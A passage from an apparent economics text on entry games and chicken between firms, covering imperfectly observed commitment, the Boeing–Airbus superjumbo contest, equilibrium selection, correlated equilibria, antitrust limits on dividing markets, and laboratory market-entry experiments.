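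The rival must also believe that the manager will follow the published contract. Once B has settled on 16 units, A's owners could secretly tell their manager to maximise profit. A would then make 22 units and earn 484 instead of 448. If B suspects this, it has little reason to cut its output. When firms compete in prices, owners should penalise sales instead of rewarding them, so that the rival sees a manager who is reluctant to cut prices.

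### What if the rival cannot see clearly?

So far we have assumed that the rival sees the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a firm can lose the advantage of moving first if its rival's observation is even slightly unreliable.

Suppose A produces first and chooses between the leader's output of 30 and the Cournot output of 20. B then chooses between 15 and 20.

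| | B makes 15 | B makes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes 30** | 450, 225 | 300, 200 |
| **A makes 20** | 500, 375 | 400, 400 |

If B sees A's output, A makes 30 and earns 450, as in the leadership example. This changes if B only gets a report of A's output that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If B is certain that A plans to make 30, it will treat a report of 20 as an error and still make 15. A could then switch to 20 and earn 500, so the plan to make 30 is not an equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both firms make 20, as they would if B had seen nothing.

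Van Damme and Hurkens, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on ignoring mixed equilibria. In one mixed equilibrium of this example, A makes 30 with 99 per cent probability. A report of 20 is then equally likely to be true or false, and B responds by making 20 about half the time. That is enough to stop A from switching, and A earns about 449, almost as much as with perfect observation. They also give a theory of equilibrium selection that picks this outcome.

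An experiment supports their side of the argument. Huck and Müller, in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in the quality of the reports, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

The rival, B, may also have to pay to find out what the leader, A, has done. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that even a small cost of observing can make commitment worthless in many standard games. If B is sure what A has done, it will not pay to check, and if B does not check, A has no reason to depart from its best reply to B's action. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precisely to observe. B also has more reason to check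 if it is unsure about A's costs, because it then cannot deduce A's action. Maggi examines this case in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*.

In chicken, the first mover can still get the outcome it wants when its rival observes its move unreliably, but the opposite outcome also becomes possible. If A has already entered and B is sure of it, B stays out whatever report it receives. But if both firms expect A to stay out, B will dismiss a report of A's entry as a mistake and enter, so A should stay out. A firm that relies on commitment therefore has good reason to make its commitment unmistakable to its rival.

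### The superjumbo

The contest between Boeing and Airbus over very large aircraft shows how hard it can be for an incumbent to commit. In the 1990s the two companies considered building airliners with 500 seats or more. *Game Theory*, a 1998 article in the magazine strategy+business, put the cost of developing one from scratch at $15 billion and described the market as too small for two. These are the payoffs of chicken, although the article called the situation a variation of the prisoner's dilemma. A company that developed such an aircraft alone would prosper, but if both did, both would probably lose money.

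Unlike its rival, however, Boeing already sold a very large aircraft. The 420-seat 747 had no competitor of its size, and Boeing made $45 million on each $150 million sale. A superjumbo from either company would take some of those sales.

We can see the effect on Boeing's incentives by adding an older product to the entry example. Suppose the incumbent earns 500 from this product and would lose 350 of that as soon as either firm launched a new one.

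| | Rival launches | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent launches** | −50 | 450 |
| **Incumbent does not launch** | 150 | 500 |

The incumbent earns more by not launching, whatever the rival does. But if it could commit to a launch and so keep the rival out, it would earn 450 instead of the 150 it gets when the rival launches alone. The incumbent therefore gains by persuading the rival that it will launch, but if the rival launches anyway, the incumbent does best not to launch.

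In 2002, Benjamin Esty and Pankaj Ghemawat interpreted the superjumbo contest as a case of failed pre-emption. Airbus and Boeing had started a joint project in 1993, but Airbus came to suspect that Boeing was using it to delay. In 1995 Airbus decided to develop a 550-seat aircraft alone, at an estimated cost of $8 billion. Boeing responded with plans for a 600-seat version of the 747 that it said would cost only $2 billion. British Airways and Singapore Airlines rejected the plane's old technology, and Boeing raised its estimate to $5 billion and then $7 billion. In early 1997 it cancelled the project. Boeing had announced plans but had not yet sunk enough money into them to make cancellation expensive.

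Al-Najjar, Aoyagi and colleagues (2006), in *Boeing and Airbus*, give a different explanation. Airbus did not know how much Boeing's experience with the 747 would reduce the cost of a new aircraft. Boeing's moves revealed information about this, which removed any advantage it had from moving first. The two explanations are compatible, since Boeing could have had both high costs and an old product to protect. But Airbus also had older products to protect. Irwin and Pavcnik predicted that the new aircraft could reduce the 747's share of the long-range wide-body market by up to 14.8 percentage points, and that Airbus's existing wide-bodies would lose even more.

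When Boeing cancelled its project, it said that airlines were moving towards direct flights in smaller aircraft and would buy fewer than 500 superjumbos between 1997 and 2014. Airbus was predicting 1,400. The strategy+business article treated Boeing's statement as a last attempt to frighten Airbus off, and correctly predicted that Airbus would go ahead. Airbus launched its superjumbo, the A380, in 2000, and Boeing launched a moderately enlarged 747 five years later.

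Boeing's forecast was much more accurate, though Boeing had a motive for making it. Airbus delivered only 251 A380s. Development cost $25 billion, according to a CNN report cited in Wings Magazine's *Airbus to cease A380 production* (2019). By 2019 the smaller twin-engined A350 had outsold the A380 three to one (World Economic Forum, 2019). That February, Emirates, by far the largest customer, cut its total order from 162 to 123. Airbus (2019) announced that it would stop deliveries in 2021 because it had no substantial backlog left.

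Airbus won the game of chicken in the sense that Boeing did not build a comparable new aircraft. But the value of a successful commitment depends on the market it secures. If demand is too low for even one firm to recover its entry cost, the firm that yields does better.

Emirates still had 117 A380s in September 2026 and plans to fly them until about 2040 (Thome, 2026, *Emirates looks at 2040 to phase out the iconic Airbus A380*). It has also said it would buy at least 100 next-generation A380s if Airbus committed to developing them (ch-aviation, *Emirates pressures Airbus to develop next-gen A380*). Airbus and Boeing are instead studying larger versions of their twin-engined A350 and 777X.

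## Who yields when neither firm can commit?

Two firms that cannot commit may still avoid a costly clash if something leads both to expect the same firm to yield. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium players will reach and why. The most obvious possible source of a shared expectation is a difference between the firms.

### Risk dominance

Suppose A's entry cost in the entry example falls to 500 while B's stays at 600. A now gains 400 if it enters alone and loses only 100 if both enter.

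| | B enters | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | −100, −200 | 400, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, 300 | 0, 0 |

Both pure equilibria remain. If everyone expects B to enter, A still does better by staying out, even though it is the stronger firm. The mixed equilibrium also remains, and it too favours the weaker firm, since B enters with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.6.

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed choosing between pure equilibria by a test they called risk dominance. For each equilibrium, we multiply the amounts each firm would lose if it alone switched, and we select the equilibrium with the larger product. When A enters and B stays out, A would lose 400 by switching and B would lose 200, for a product of 80,000. When B enters and A stays out, the losses are 300 and 100, for a product of 30,000, so risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which A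 enters.

The firms' beliefs make the reason for multiplying easier to see. A enters if it puts the chance of B entering below 0.8, and B enters if it puts the chance of A entering below 0.6. Suppose A has no idea what B's estimate is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that B's estimate is below 0.6 is then 0.6, so A puts the chance of B entering at 0.6. That is below A's threshold of 0.8, so A enters. B reasons the same way and puts the chance of A entering at 0.8. That is above B's threshold of 0.6, so B stays out.

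Lecture notes from the University of Tokyo give an equivalent test, which adds up the minimum confidence each firm needs. For A to enter alone, A must be at least 20 per cent sure that B will stay out, and B at least 60 per cent sure that A will enter, a total of 80 per cent. For B to enter alone, A must be at least 80 per cent sure that B will enter, and B at least 40 per cent sure that A will stay out, a total of 120 per cent. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with a total below 100 per cent, which here is the one where A enters alone.

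In an entry game, the test always selects the firm with the higher belief threshold, which may not be the firm with more to gain. A firm that would make 3,000 alone but lose 2,500 if both entered has a threshold of about 0.55, so it should yield to B, whose threshold is higher.

If the firms are identical, the two products are equal and the test selects neither pure equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten's theory then selects the mixed equilibrium, because it has to treat identical players alike. But if the firms' costs differ by even 1, the test selects the equilibrium that favours the lower-cost firm. This prediction is hard to believe unless both firms know their costs very precisely.

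### Rough knowledge of who is stronger

A little uncertainty about the payoffs strengthens the case for risk dominance. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) study what they call global games, in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error.

Suppose A's entry cost is 600 − θ and B's is 600 + θ, so θ measures A's advantage. All values of θ in a wide range, positive and negative, are equally likely. Each firm has its own estimate of θ, which is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 10 in either direction.

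If A's estimate is above 200, A enters whatever it expects B to do, because it would make money even if both entered. If B's estimate is above 300, B stays out whatever it expects A to do, because it would lose money even as a monopolist. These extreme cases affect what the firms do when their estimates are less extreme.

Suppose B's estimate is 195. B expects to make 105 by entering alone, and its belief threshold is 0.21. There is a 28 per cent chance that A's estimate is above 200, in which case A is certain to enter. This probability is above B's threshold, so B should stay out. By the same calculation, B should stay out whenever its estimate is above about 193. A can work this out, so it enters whenever its own estimate is above about 179. B then stays out whenever its estimate is above about 173, and repeating the argument lowers both firms' cutoffs further.

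A matching argument starts from very negative values of θ, where B is certain to enter, and works upwards. The two arguments meet close to zero. A enters if its estimate of θ is above about −1, and B enters if its estimate is below about 1. The lower-cost firm therefore enters alone in nearly every case, which is the risk-dominant outcome. The firms make mistakes only when they are almost equal. If θ is zero, both enter about 30 per cent of the time, but if A's advantage is more than about 11, they never both enter.

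Van Damme and Carlsson prove that, in general, for games with two players and two actions, repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leads the players to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. In the original entry game, where both firms knew the payoffs exactly, the same process eliminated nothing.

The result depends on which values of θ the firms consider possible. If both knew that θ was between −100 and 100, neither would have a dominant action, and the argument would have no first step. It would then be an equilibrium for A always to enter and B always to stay out, and so would the reverse. The errors must also be about something that affects both firms. When each firm has a small private cost unrelated to its rival's, as in Harsanyi's explanation of mixed strategies, both pure equilibria remain.

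A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes a large applied literature on global games, including work on speculative attacks on currencies, in which each speculator is keener to sell if others sell. In chicken, each firm is less keen to enter if its rival enters. With two firms, we can give chicken the same structure as a currency attack by treating "A enters" and "B stays out" as matching actions, since each makes the other more attractive. This relabelling fails with three firms because two of them would have to share a label and would still want to do the opposite of each other. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2021) prove in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* that the global games approach still selects a single equilibrium for a class of such games with any number of players, as long as the players' payoffs differ.

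Private costs can also determine who enters if they vary enough. Suppose each firm has an extra cost, known only to itself, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. If the basic entry costs are 500 for A and 600 for B, then in the only equilibrium A enters if its extra cost is below about 333 and B enters if its own is below about 133, so A enters about a third of the time and B about 13 per cent of the time. Espín-Sánchez, Parra and Wang (2023) call an equilibrium "herculean" if stronger firms, meaning those better able to endure competition, are more willing to enter. They show that a herculean equilibrium always exists in the settings economists usually study, and give conditions under which it is the only equilibrium.

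### Assuming that the better firm stays

Economists who model whole industries often need a single prediction and cannot work through what every firm believes. They can instead rule out implausible equilibria directly. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) does this for markets with at most two firms. The firms' technology improves at different rates, and a firm that leaves cannot return.

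If the entry costs in the last table were yearly upkeep costs instead, the table would describe two firms deciding whether to stay in the market. In equilibrium, either B leaves, A leaves, or both randomise. In the last two cases A, the more profitable firm, leaves more often than B. Abbring and colleagues therefore consider only what they call natural equilibria, in which a firm never leaves while a rival with worse technology stays. Their reasons are that more profitable firms survive more often in the data, and that a planner maximising total surplus would not close the better firm and keep the worse one, provided the better firm also adds more to that surplus.

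A natural equilibrium provably exists and is essentially unique, meaning that any two such equilibria differ only in events with zero probability, such as an exact tie between profit and cost. Firms with equal technology still randomise when the market can support only one of them.

That randomisation makes the model easier to solve. A firm that is indifferent between staying and leaving expects to earn zero from staying, so its value is known without working out what happens next. The calculation starts with two firms that have the best technology and works back to less advanced pairs. Solving the model for one example, a study of competition policy in a growing market, took 10.2 seconds on a single processor core.

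The restriction is an assumption about how firms behave, so the proof of uniqueness doesn't explain why a weaker firm would expect to lose. The proof also requires the same firm to be more profitable at every level of demand. That excludes the shrinking markets of Ghemawat and Nalebuff, where a small plant can survive on sales too low for a large one. The argument doesn't extend easily to three firms either, because an incumbent might then welcome one strong rival whose presence keeps out two weaker ones.

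### Focal points and conventions

If the firms have identical costs, they need some other difference to tell them apart, though it does not have to affect their profits. Thomas Schelling's focal points, such as Grand Central Station for two New Yorkers who need to meet, work because each person expects the other to notice the same thing. Two supermarket chains might both expect a new town to go to the chain with the nearest existing shop, even if distance makes no difference to their costs.

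John Maynard Smith applied the same idea to animals that fight over territory. Two equally strong animals can avoid a fight if the one that arrived first stays and the other retreats. The rule works even if neither animal knows why it exists, as long as both can tell which arrived first.

Such a rule would last in the entry game because neither firm would gain by breaking it. Suppose each firm is the nearer one in half of the towns, and both follow the rule that the nearer firm enters. Each firm then earns 300 in half the towns and nothing in the others, for an average of 150. A firm that always entered would earn 300 in half the towns and lose 200 in the others, for an average of 50. A firm that never entered would earn nothing. Both firms also earn more under the rule than in the mixed equilibrium, where the average profit is zero.

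But the opposite rule, that the more distant firm enters, would be just as stable. Payoffs alone cannot explain which rule firms follow, or which of several differences between them they will notice. If A relies on distance and B relies on which firm announced its plans first, both may enter.

### One population or two

Conventions can also emerge without anyone noticing a focal point, if many players meet repeatedly and gradually switch to whichever strategy has been earning more. Biologists study this process with the hawk-dove game, which has the same payoffs as chicken. Whether a convention emerges depends on which players meet each other.

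Suppose first that all firms belong to one population and each can meet any other. If fewer than 60 per cent enter, entering pays better than staying out, so more firms enter. If more than 60 per cent enter, entering loses money, so some firms stop entering. The share of firms that enter settles at 60 per cent, which equals the probability of entry in the mixed equilibrium.

Now suppose that national chains meet only local shops. If 60 per cent of each group enters, neither has any reason to change. But if the share of chains that enter rises to 65 per cent, a local shop loses 25 on average by entering, so fewer local shops enter. Once their share has fallen to 50 per cent, a chain gains 50 on average by entering, so more chains enter. The gap keeps growing until all the chains enter and all the local shops stay out. If slightly more local shops had entered at the start instead, all the local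 shops would have ended up entering and all the chains would have stayed out.

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested both cases with groups of 10 or 12 students. A student earned 15 for being aggressive against a player who yielded, 9 if both yielded, 3 for yielding to an aggressor and 0 if neither yielded. In each two-minute period, students could change their action at any moment and earned payoffs continuously. Half the periods matched each student with all the others, and the other half split the students into two groups and matched each student only with the other group. Students were not told which kind of matching was in force.

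| By the end of a period | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' shares of aggressive players | 23 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| Total payoff, as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

With one population, the share of aggressive players reached the predicted two thirds within seconds and stayed close to it. The gap of 23 points in that column is about what chance alone would produce. With two populations, one group became mostly aggressive and the other mostly yielded, even though complete separation would give the first group five times as much as the second. The separation was still incomplete after two minutes.

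The computer chose everyone's first action at random in each period, and these actions also affected the outcome. Groups returned to the previous period's roles about 90 per cent of the time when the first actions clearly favoured those roles, but took the old and the opposite roles about equally often when the first actions clearly favoured the opposite ones.

Real firms may meet rivals from both their own group and another. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, analyse players who use the same action against both groups. By their formulas, both groups in the entry example would mix if fewer than half of encounters were with the other group. Between half and 60 per cent, one group would always enter and the other would mix. Above 60 per cent, the groups would take fixed roles. Their experiment broadly supported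 the theory, but the point at which groups separated varied considerably between sessions.

This approach suits shops or restaurants that meet similar rivals in many towns. It is less useful for two aircraft makers that face each other once in a generation, because they have no large population to learn from.

### A signal that both firms receive

Two firms can also let an outside event, such as a coin toss, decide which of them enters. If both expect the winner to enter, the loser again has no reason to enter. In the original entry example, each firm then earns 150 on average, as with the rule about distance.

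In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced a more general idea, the correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws an outcome at random, using probabilities the players know, and tells each player only its own move. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow the recommendation when it expects the other to do so. A coin toss is a simple example, but players can sometimes do better if neither knows exactly what the mediator told the other.

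In the leadership example, if one firm leads, it earns 450 and the other earns 225. If both wait, each earns 400, and if both lead, neither earns anything. Under the best private recommendations, both firms are told to wait with probability 9/13, only A is told to lead with probability 2/13, and only B is told to lead with probability 2/13.

| | Both lead | One leads | Both wait | Average profit per firm | Average consumer surplus |
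|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coin toss | 0% | 100% | 0% | 337.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 3% | 30% | 67% | 368 | 896 |
| Private recommendations | 0% | 31% | 69% | 381 | 865 |

The firms earn less with the coin toss than with no signal, because with the coin toss they never both wait. Their combined earnings are 800 when both wait and 675 when one leads. The private recommendations preserve most of the joint waiting and eliminate the price wars.

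A firm told to lead knows that its rival has been told to wait, so it earns 450 by obeying and 400 by disobeying. A firm told to wait thinks there is a 2/11 chance that its rival will lead. This equals its belief threshold, so it expects about 368 whether it waits or leads. If the mediator told both firms to wait any more often, a firm told to wait would lead instead. The mediator can make waiting the more profitable choice for that firm by telling each firm to lead slightly more often. If each firm leads alone with probability 1/6, a firm told to wait expects 365 from waiting and 360 from leading, and the average profit falls only to about 379.

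The mediator's recommendations must stay private, because if two firms discovered that both had been told to wait, each would want to lead. In the entry example, private recommendations cannot improve on the coin toss, because if both firms stayed out they would forgo the market's profit.

### Do people follow recommendations?

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, gave players of chicken private recommendations. Following them would have earned each player 31.1 points on average, compared with 28.5 from a fair coin toss. According to Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, subjects followed the recommendations about 80 per cent of the time.

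Cason and Sharma also had people play against robots that always followed recommendations. The subjects then followed their own recommendations too, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Concern about the other player's income therefore doesn't explain why people disobeyed when they played against humans. They probably disobeyed because they doubted that the other player would obey.

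Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow any advice that forms an equilibrium or only advice that raises their earnings. Their 192 subjects earned 9 for being aggressive against a player who yielded, 7 each if both yielded, 3 for yielding to an aggressor and 0 each if neither yielded. Every subject played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The "good" recommendations were equally likely to tell both players to yield, only the first to yield, or only the second. The "bad" ones told both to be aggressive a fifth of the time and otherwise told only one to yield. The "very good" ones told both to yield 80 per cent of the time. They did not form an equilibrium, because a player told to yield would expect to earn 8 by disobeying and about 6.6 by obeying.

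| Recommendations | Average payoff if everyone obeyed | Followed | Would match by chance in the mixed equilibrium | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 5.39 |
| Fair coin toss | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

Subjects mostly ignored the very good recommendations, so they were not simply trying to please the experimenters. They followed the bad ones little more often than chance. To be persuasive, advice therefore had to be an equilibrium and offer players more than they could expect without it.

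Even useful recommendations raised payoffs only slightly. The coin toss could have raised the average payoff from 5.39 to 6 but raised it only to 5.65. Differences in payoffs between the four kinds of recommendation were not statistically significant. Without recommendations, both players were aggressive in 16 per cent of encounters, exactly the rate in the mixed equilibrium, although some sessions drifted towards fixed roles.

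In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) chose payoffs that made a coin toss and private recommendations equally profitable. Players followed 78 per cent of the recommendations based on a coin toss and 72 per cent of the private ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when told to yield, they complied 88 per cent of the time with the coin toss and 75 per cent of the time with private recommendations, a significant difference. After a coin toss, a player told to yield knew that the other had been told to be aggressive, so disobeying would mean losing 9 points. The expected loss from disobeying a private recommendation to yield was only 3 points.

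Players told to be aggressive after a coin toss obeyed only 69 per cent of the time. Bone and colleagues suggest that some preferred the equal payoffs from both yielding. Firms that answer to shareholders may be less willing to give up profit for equality, but they have the same reason as the players to doubt that a rival will obey.

### Where the law draws the line

Firms that agree on who should enter may break the law, even if the market has room for only one. American law prohibits competitors from dividing markets between them. European law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate through contact that falls short of an agreement.

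*Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* concerned two companies that prepared law graduates for the bar exam and competed intensely in Georgia in the late 1970s. In 1980 Harcourt Brace Jovanovich agreed to stop competing in Georgia in return for a share of BRG's revenue, and BRG agreed not to compete elsewhere. BRG's price rose from $150 to more than $400. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face.

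Using a mediator does not avoid the problem. In 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped organise cartels in plastic additives, although it sold nothing in those markets.

In the entry example, agreeing to toss a coin would raise total surplus by preventing duplicate investment and empty markets. But consumers would lose the chance of two competing sellers and be slightly worse off on average, which is a reason to forbid the agreement if the law aims to protect them. In the leadership example, the private recommendations also raise profits at consumers' expense.

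Firms may lawfully reach the same result without contact, for instance if the higher-cost firm infers that its rival will enter and therefore stays out. A government can also choose the entrant by auctioning a single licence. If the two identical firms both bid, competition should push the licence price up to about 300, so the public receives the monopoly profit that the firms would otherwise have wasted fighting for the market.

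## What do entry experiments and market data show?

Few markets have an auctioneer to choose the entrant, so how often firms clash has to be measured. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and record every decision, but the players are usually students with little at stake. Market data cover real firms but show only who entered, not what each firm expected its rival to do.

### Does entry match the size of the market?

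In the usual experiment, several players decide at the same time whether to enter a market with a capacity of c. A player who stays out earns v. If m players enter, each of them earns

v + r(c − m),

where r is a positive number. Entering pays more than staying out only if the number of entrants is below c. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, point out that with two players and a capacity between 1 and 2, the game is similar to chicken. The entry example has this form, with v = 0, r = 500 and c = 1.6. A lone entrant earns 500 × 0.6 = 300, and two entrants lose 500 × 0.4 = 200 each.

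With more players and a whole-number capacity c, a pure equilibrium has either c or c − 1 entrants. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which all n players enter with the same probability, (c − 1)/(n − 1), and the average number of entrants is between c − 1 and c.

Amnon Rapoport ran an early version of the game in 1995. Players saw ten different capacities, each twice. By the last session, the correlation between capacity and the number of entrants was 0.91. In *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, Seale and Olson (2001) repeated the game 100 times with groups of 20. The table shows the average results of their three basic groups for five of the ten capacities.

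| Capacity | Average entrants, mixed equilibrium | Average entrants, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| 15 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| 19 | 18.9 | 18.2 |

Although the players could not communicate, only slightly too many entered small markets and only slightly too few entered large ones. The number of entrants also varied from trial to trial about as much as it would if everyone randomised. The standard deviation averaged 1.9 entrants at a capacity of 15, against about 2.0 in the mixed equilibrium, and 2.6 at a capacity of 11, against 2.2.

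The individual choices do not fit the mixed equilibrium. Rapoport's players followed fixed rules, which differed greatly between players. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports that such differences do not shrink with practice. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) likewise found that groups of 20 coordinated quickly even though their members decided in very different ways.

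Fixed rules can produce the right number of entrants without anyone randomising. If one player enters whenever the capacity is at least 1, another whenever it is at least 2, and so on up to 20, then exactly c players enter a market with a capacity of c.

An accurate total is therefore weak evidence of what each player believes. Payoffs depend on how many others enter, so players need a good forecast of that number but don't need to know who the entrants will be. When the total is close to capacity, entering and staying out earn almost the same, so a player loses little by following almost any personal rule.

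Good coordination in large groups is weak evidence that two firms would avoid a clash. In a group of 20, one player's unexpected entry may cancel out another's unexpected absence. When a firm has only one rival, no other player's decision can offset a wrong forecast of what that rival will do.

### Do players with lower costs enter?

Seale and Olson also ran two groups in which players had different entry costs, from 1 to 5, with four players at each level. Everyone knew how the costs were distributed. In the efficient equilibrium, the players with the lowest costs enter.

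| Entry cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials entered, efficient equilibrium | 85% | 60% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Share of trials entered, observed | 46% | 66% | 45% | 29% | 26% |

These predictions follow from the experiment's payoffs. Seale and Olson report figures half as large for costs of 2, 3 and 4, apparently because they counted only one of the two groups.

On average, 8.5 players entered, close to the predicted 8.0, but many of them were not the players the theory predicted would enter. Those with a cost of 5 should never have entered, yet they did so in a quarter of the trials. In *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups with asymmetric players*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter also found that equilibrium theory explained the total number of entrants better than it explained individual choices.

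A cost advantage did not determine who entered, even though everyone knew that some players had lower costs than others. This is a problem for theories in which both firms expect the lower-cost firm to enter. But only eight people played at each cost level, so a few with unusual habits could affect the figures. The result also may not apply to two firms, because a firm with one rival can follow that rival's costs more closely than a player with 19 rivals can.

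### Do groups sort themselves?

If the same players meet often enough, some might learn to enter every time and the rest to stay out. Duffy and Hopkins show that two common models of learning predict this. In reinforcement learning, players keep a score for each action. They add what they earn to the score of the action they took, and choose each action with a probability proportional to its score. In stochastic fictitious play, players also add to the other action's score what it would have earned.

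With two firms, play in both models eventually moves away from the mixed equilibrium and towards a pure one, as in the example of national chains and local shops. But it can move towards the mixed equilibrium for a while first. A short experiment may therefore end while players are near the mixed equilibrium, even though they would not stay there.

Duffy and Hopkins had nine groups of six students play the same market entry game for 100 rounds. The market's capacity was 2.1, and staying out paid $8. A single entrant earned $10.20, two earned $8.20 each and three earned $6.20 each. In a pure equilibrium, two players always enter and the other four stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22, which gives 1.32 entrants on average.

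The table reports the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality, as a measure of sorting. The coefficient is 0 if all six players enter equally often and 0.67 if only two players ever enter.

| What players saw after each round | Average entrants, last 50 rounds | Sorting, all rounds | Sorting, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoff | 1.83 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Also the number of entrants | 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
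| Also each player's choice | 2.09 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Players sorted themselves most fully into entrants and non-entrants when they could see who had entered. Two of the three groups with this information reached a pure equilibrium and stayed there until the end, one from round 54 and the other from round 85. The third held one for only seven rounds. Neither learning model predicts that the entrants' identities should matter, since payoffs depend only on the number of entrants. Identities may matter because players who can recognize a persistent entrant come to expect that person to enter again.

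In the group that settled first, three players fought over two places, much as firms do in a war of attrition. From round 31 to round 40, each earned an average of $6.20 a round, $1.80 less than by staying out. One player eventually gave up. The two winners had each lost $18 in those ten rounds compared with staying out, but afterwards each gained only $0.20 a round, or less than $10 by the end. A wish to secure a profitable place cannot fully explain the fight. The players may have expected it to end sooner, or disliked giving way.

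The groups with the least information also sorted themselves, but more slowly. Their members did not know the payoff formula or even that they were playing with other people. Players can therefore come close to equilibrium without holding correct beliefs about their rivals.

Each condition had only three groups, and the gain from being one of two entrants was small. Duffy and Hopkins reply that small differences are unavoidable in this game because in equilibrium neither action can be much better than the other. This is true for the capacity they chose, but not for the entry example, where a lone entrant earns 300 more than its rival.

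### Betting on one's own skill

Some excess entry may arise because people misjudge themselves rather than their rivals. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) ran an experiment in which an entrant's profit depended on its rank. In a market with a capacity of c, the c highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so the entrants' combined profit was zero if five more than c entered. Ranks were random in half the rounds and depended on a test of skill in the other half. Players learned their rank only after making all their decisions.

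Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment and compared the results.

| Average combined profit of the entrants | Random ranks | Ranks based on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, all groups | $16.87 | −$1.56 |
| Groups not told about the skill test when recruited | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Groups told about it when recruited | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
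| Danková and Servátka, all groups | $29.27 | $26.15 |

In the original experiment, nearly two extra people entered each round when they were betting on their skill, and each surplus entrant cost the group $10. The number rose to almost three when people had volunteered knowing that skill would count. Camerer and Lovallo suggested that these volunteers forgot that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason, an error they called reference group neglect.

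The players also forecast the number of entrants and earned money if they were right. Camerer and Lovallo used these forecasts to test whether players entered because they expected few rivals or because they expected to beat them, and concluded that the second reason was the main one. In the terms of the entry game, such a player may estimate the chance of rival entry correctly but exaggerate M or underestimate L. A better forecast of the rival's decision would not correct that mistake.

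Danková and Servátka did not reproduce the result. The difference in profit between random and skill-based ranks was small and not statistically significant. They also found no effect in a second experiment, in which people added numbers instead of answering questions about sport and current events. Six of the original eight groups were all men, whereas half of the 118 participants in their first experiment were women. Gender may not be the whole explanation, since the new groups entered less even when ranks were random.

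In the skill-based rounds, the players predicted 6.23 entrants on average, close to the actual average of 6.26. Individual forecasts could still have been far off, but the players did not systematically overlook their competition.

Grieco and Hogarth explain excess entry without assuming overconfidence. They argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, and report an experiment that supports this. If they are right, someone with a realistic view of their own skill might still enter too readily.

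### When entry attracts more entry

Firms can often see who has already entered. Duffy and Ochs (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games*, tested whether seeing earlier entrants matters, but in their games entry becomes more attractive as others enter, which resembles a currency attack rather than chicken.

In one version, ten players chose at the same time whether to enter. Staying out paid 20. Entering paid an announced amount Y if enough players entered, and nothing otherwise. A higher Y required fewer entrants. The theory of global games predicted that players would enter if Y was at least 42. In a second version, players had ten rounds in which to enter and could see how many others had entered. An early entrant could then encourage the rest, so in the efficient equilibrium everyone entered if Y was at least 21.

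The actual cut-offs averaged about 30 in the first version and 28 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seeing earlier entrants had little effect on how high Y had to be. This result does not apply to chicken, where a visible entrant should discourage its rival.

Seale and Olson added a similar feature to a market with limited capacity by penalising entrants unless at least ten people entered. After the first ten trials, nobody entered a market with a capacity of 10, 11 or 12. Ten entrants in a market with a capacity of 12 would each have gained, but no player could expect nine others to enter.

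### Why profits do not predict which firm enters

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually observe which firms are in each market and try to infer their profits. Suppose a researcher knows that a firm earns 900 before entry costs if it is alone and 400 if it has a rival, but does not know either firm's entry cost. This table shows the pure equilibria.

| | B's cost below 400 | B's cost from 400 to 900 | B's cost above 900 |
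|---|---|---|---|
| **A's cost below 400** | Both enter | A alone | A alone |
| **A's cost from 400 to 900** | B alone | A alone or B alone | A alone |
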